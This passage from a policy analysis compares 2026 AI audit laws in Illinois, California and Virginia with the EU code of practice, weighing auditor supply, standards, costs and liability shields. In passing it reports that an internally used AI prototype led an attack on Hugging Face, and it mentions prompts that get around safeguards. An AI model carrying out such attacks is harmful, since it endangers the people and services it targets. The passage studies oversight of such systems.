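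The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor does not have to check compliance with the Act's separate sections on accident reporting and whistleblower protection. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as an audit of compliance with the Act, which is broader than the text requires.

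Illinois sets no danger thresholds, so a company can pass the audit by following its own rules, even if they are lenient. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the Act does not mention testing a model, so an auditor could probably complete the work from documents and interviews alone. The company may insist that the auditor read the documents on its premises and take no notes.

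Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials who ask for the report also get only a redacted copy, so an official who suspects the company of hiding an embarrassing finding cannot simply read the original. The company must keep the full version for as long as it offers a model and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist if a dispute reaches court.

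Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists skipping the audit among the violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is also about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost. A first fine would therefore not deter a company that wanted to avoid an audit, but bad publicity and the higher penalty for repeat violations might.

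### California, Virginia and the EU

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to prepare a system for approving "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must set criteria for their expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending those that fall short. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

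The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. The people doing the audit may not seek a job there until it is over. Lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have banned them from taking such a job for a further 12 months.

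AB 1405 also requires each report to list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This helps readers see what a favourable opinion leaves out. Registration itself is weaker evidence of quality. To register, an auditor submits a description of its services, its procedures and any certifications, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

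Virginia has not gone as far. Its HB 797 directs a state commission on technology to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The advocacy group expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside tests if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

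| Measure | Must a developer have an outside check? | Subject | Does it cover bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | Compliance with rules on catastrophic risk | No |
| California SB 813 | No | Risks from any AI system | Possibly, depending on the criteria |
| California AB 1405 | No | Compliance with any state law | Yes, if the audit concerns discrimination law |
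| Virginia HB 797 | No | Licensing of auditors | Undecided |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it signs, with exceptions | Severe risks from the most capable models | Not among its main risks |

CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. The Illinois law does fairly well on the first problem because it covers models that a company uses only internally, like the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

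Illinois does badly on the second. Suppose a developer's model powered hiring tools across the country and unfairly rejected a million women. This would not count as a catastrophic risk, because it would cause no physical injury or property damage. The Illinois audit does not help the supermarket's applicants, and California's laws help them only if another law or a customer requires an audit for discrimination.

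### Are there enough auditors?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) reports that Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, estimated in 2025 that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the expertise to certify AI systems under the bill as it then stood. Latham & Watkins expect a similar shortage in Illinois, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the state's Act demands.

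If the law requires more audits than competent auditors can do, companies will hire incompetent ones, and the public may trust the results. But how serious the shortage is depends on how many audits the law requires. Few companies have both the revenue and the computing power to fall under the Illinois law, and METR covered four that probably do in a single pilot study. Yearly audits of every employer that uses software to rank applicants would require far more auditors, though each audit would be simpler.

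Supporters of a mandate reply that auditors will not train for work that nobody has to buy. Groves and colleagues described AI assurance in 2025 as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and voluntary demand had done little to change that. Specialist firms took up the work under New York's hiring law, which gives the supporters' argument some support. But one of those audits used randomly generated scores, so a legal requirement can increase the number of auditors without making them competent.

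Supervising auditors could help, but neither Illinois nor California combines supervision with mandatory audits in its 2026 law. Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but in practice the developer that hires the auditor is the first to judge this. California will approve verification organisations and register auditors, but does not require anyone to use them.

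Illinois gave companies and auditors almost 18 months to prepare. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit first, which would also give auditors practice. The timing is still tight, because California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois requirement begins. Developers will probably have to choose their first auditors before those criteria are available.

Governments could also pay to train auditors before requiring audits. The think tank interface has urged the EU and its member states to support a market for outside assessment through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own testing bodies. Public money would let auditors gain experience without depending on the companies they examine. But unless a law or contract gave the auditors access, companies could still turn them away.

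### Can auditors work without settled standards?

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a hearing. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber argued that the field lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. TechNet, a technology industry group, wanted California to build on the work of established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization instead of creating new ones.

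Industry groups have an interest in delaying audit requirements, but people who want outside assessment also recognize that AI systems are hard to evaluate. In its review of the 2026 proposals, CDT says it is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. If two auditors disagreed about whether a model was safe, a court would have no accepted standard for deciding between them.

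A compliance audit avoids much of this difficulty because the auditor only has to check whether the company followed its own rules. Illinois can therefore start before the science is settled, but its auditors may have little to say about whether the company's tests were any good. That is acceptable for a first round of audits if readers understand what the auditor checked, but later audits should go further.

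California similarly narrowed its plans. A 2026 version of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. The final definition of a covered audit refers only to controls that companies need to comply with state law. The agency must still consider whether verification organisations can assess risks and choose suitable methods, so better standards could come later.

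Delaying audits also delays better standards, because people discover what a standard leaves out by using it. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. Both provisions are sensible ways to start with incomplete rules, provided the state revises those rules when audits miss something.

### Who can afford an audit?

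Audit fees burden small companies most, but the Illinois revenue threshold largely removes this objection for frontier developers. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, a company that just meets the threshold would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on a basic audit and perhaps 1% on the most thorough kind.

Under the revenue threshold, however, a company with $400 million in revenue could train a model as dangerous as a larger rival's and need no audit. A threshold based only on the model's abilities would match the danger more closely, but it would depend on the tests whose reliability is in doubt, whereas anyone with access to a company's accounts can check its revenue.

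The estimates may also be too low for work that involves a lot of testing. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If auditors cannot pay for their own computing power, the company they are auditing can decide how much testing they do.

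Fees can also keep small audit firms out of the market. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law lets the state charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the system. If fees covered the whole estimate, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year if 50 registered, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 did. The state could charge less and cover the difference, and the final system may cost less than the estimate. But a two-person firm that specialises in testing hiring tools for disability bias could not afford the higher fees.

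Accounting firms have another advantage over their smaller competitors, which have to learn AB 1405's new requirements on independence and reporting. The law treats accounting firms as meeting those requirements if they follow their profession's existing rules, so that they don't have to follow two sets of rules.

### Conflicting state rules

Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. Levi and colleagues describe the law as part of an emerging patchwork. A company that had to satisfy 50 different audit laws would spend money on paperwork that it could otherwise spend on safety.

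So far the state laws conflict only slightly. California, New York and Illinois use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three require safety frameworks and public reports on new models. They differ on details such as the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. Only Illinois requires an audit, so the three states have no conflicting audit requirements.

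Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit" and that she expects other states to follow. Illinois and California have partly prepared for overlapping audit requirements. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent. California's agency must, where practicable, accept reports that auditors prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

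A single federal law would be simpler for companies, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes one as unlikely soon. It also reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which is some evidence that at least one large developer considered its demands bearable. States have good reason to copy each other's definitions to avoid conflicting rules, but the risk of conflict is a weak argument against requiring audits at all, especially while Congress has not offered an alternative.

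### Can a passed audit protect a company in court?

SB 813 began as a proposal to protect companies from lawsuits in return for certification. The table shows how the protection shrank.

| Version | What certification or an audit would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat most claims for injury or property damage caused by a certified AI system |
| Amendments agreed in spring 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer had taken due care, until someone produced evidence to the contrary |
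| Law signed in September 2026 | Count as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The March version protected anyone involved with a certified system, not only its developer, unless their misconduct was intentional. The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason to avoid looking for dangers in certified products, since knowing about a danger might make their conduct intentional.

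It also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. Companies would pay more for a certificate that could prevent harsher lawsuits, so a lenient certifier could earn more. Groups that usually disagree, including the state's Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, opposed the bill for different reasons.

The spring amendments limited the protection to developers and let a court disregard it if there was evidence of carelessness. People who sue for negligence normally have to show carelessness anyway, so this version would have changed the law much less. Later versions dropped even that presumption, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The final wording is close to what the consumer lawyers had recommended. A company can present its audit as evidence that it was careful, and the injured person can argue that the audit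 was weak or covered something else. An audit that found problems could help the injured person.

Certification is voluntary, and dropping the legal protection removed the bill's main incentive for developers to seek it. Customers or insurers might demand certification, but if they don't, the system could remain largely unused. Some opponents of the protection had already proposed the simpler solution of requiring developers to accept regulation without giving them anything in exchange. The failure to trade legal protection for certification makes the case for a mandate somewhat stronger.

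The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the Senate adopted in May, stated that the Act would not limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law. It also gave injured people no new right to sue over violations. A jury might still take an auditor's finding that a company "substantially complied" as proof that the company was careful, when the auditor had only compared its conduct with rules the company wrote itself. Illinois could reduce this danger by adopting California's requirement to state an audit's limits.

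After SB 813's version of legal protection failed, a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), also proposed to protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would protect companies in return for less than an audit, since nobody would have to check whether the protocol worked.

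### What could the alternatives do?

An audit is one of several ways to identify dangerous or unfair systems. The table compares what each approach can discover and what it can force a company to do.

| Approach | What it can find | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Internal assessment | Almost anything, including faults in unreleased models | Only what the company's managers accept |
| Public disclosure | Weak policies and broken promises, if the company reports them | Publication, and penalties for false statements |
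| Government testing | Dangerous abilities and behaviour in the models that testers receive | Nothing if it is voluntary; changes or delay if the law allows |
| Liability | The causes of harm that has already happened | Compensation |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Failures that an outsider can trigger | Nothing by themselves |
| Illinois audit | Departures from the company's own safety rules | Access to records, publication and, through the state, fines |

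Internal assessment has the widest reach, and an outside audit would be nearly impossible without the records it produces. But the company alone decides how to respond to what it finds, as when OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June 2026 warning. An auditor could at least tell people outside the company when an alarm procedure has failed.

Public disclosure is cheaper than an audit, and California, New York and Illinois require it from large frontier developers. It lets researchers compare companies' policies and notice when one weakens its rules. But a published policy doesn't show whether the company follows it. False statements are illegal in Illinois, but an official is unlikely to recognise one without seeing the company's records. Adding an audit to a disclosure law addresses this weakness, so the two work better together than as alternatives.

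Government testers can examine a model's behaviour, which the Illinois auditor may never do. They do not rely on the company for future work, and a government can give them secret information about weapons that it would not share with a private firm. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Such a review depends on the company's cooperation, but a compulsory one would give the government great power over which products reach the market, and its staff would have to keep up with several companies' releases. Testing a model also reveals little about whether employees follow safety rules between releases.

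Liability covers harms that no legislator thought to list, including many that an auditor would not look for. The Senate Judiciary Committee argues that the risk of being sued gives companies a reason to keep looking for dangers after they have met the minimum requirements. Liability also compensates victims. But it takes effect only after the harm, and they have to discover that AI played a part and prove it. After a catastrophe the damages could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the accidents that Illinois worries about most.

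Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws. Similar rewards for AI could attract thousands of people with different skills and languages, and a company would pay only for results. Rewards work well for problems that a customer can reproduce, such as a prompt that gets around a safeguard, but poorly for gradual or hidden ones. No customer can test a model that a company uses only internally, and one applicant's rejection does not show whether a system rejects some groups more often than others. Companies could also set the rules so that embarrassing findings earned nothing. The Illinois Act will let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not provide for a reward.

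None of these alternatives gives an outsider a legal right to check whether a frontier developer does what it has publicly promised. That is a good reason to require the limited audit that Illinois has chosen, and the companies it covers can afford it. Officials would have more reason to trust the results if they could read the full reports and if someone other than the developer approved the auditors. Requiring auditors to certify that models are safe would be premature, because they do not yet have reliable methods for determining that.

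The case for compulsory bias audits is different because auditors already know how to compare selection rates. New York's experience suggests that the bigger problem is identifying which employers have to comply. A 2025 California bill, AB 1018, took a broader approach. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, it would have required outside audits of both the developers and the deployers of automated systems that make important decisions about people. Deployers would also have had to tell people about the system and let them opt out, correct errors and appeal. Under such a law, a rejected supermarket applicant could ask for a new decision without first having to find the audit report.
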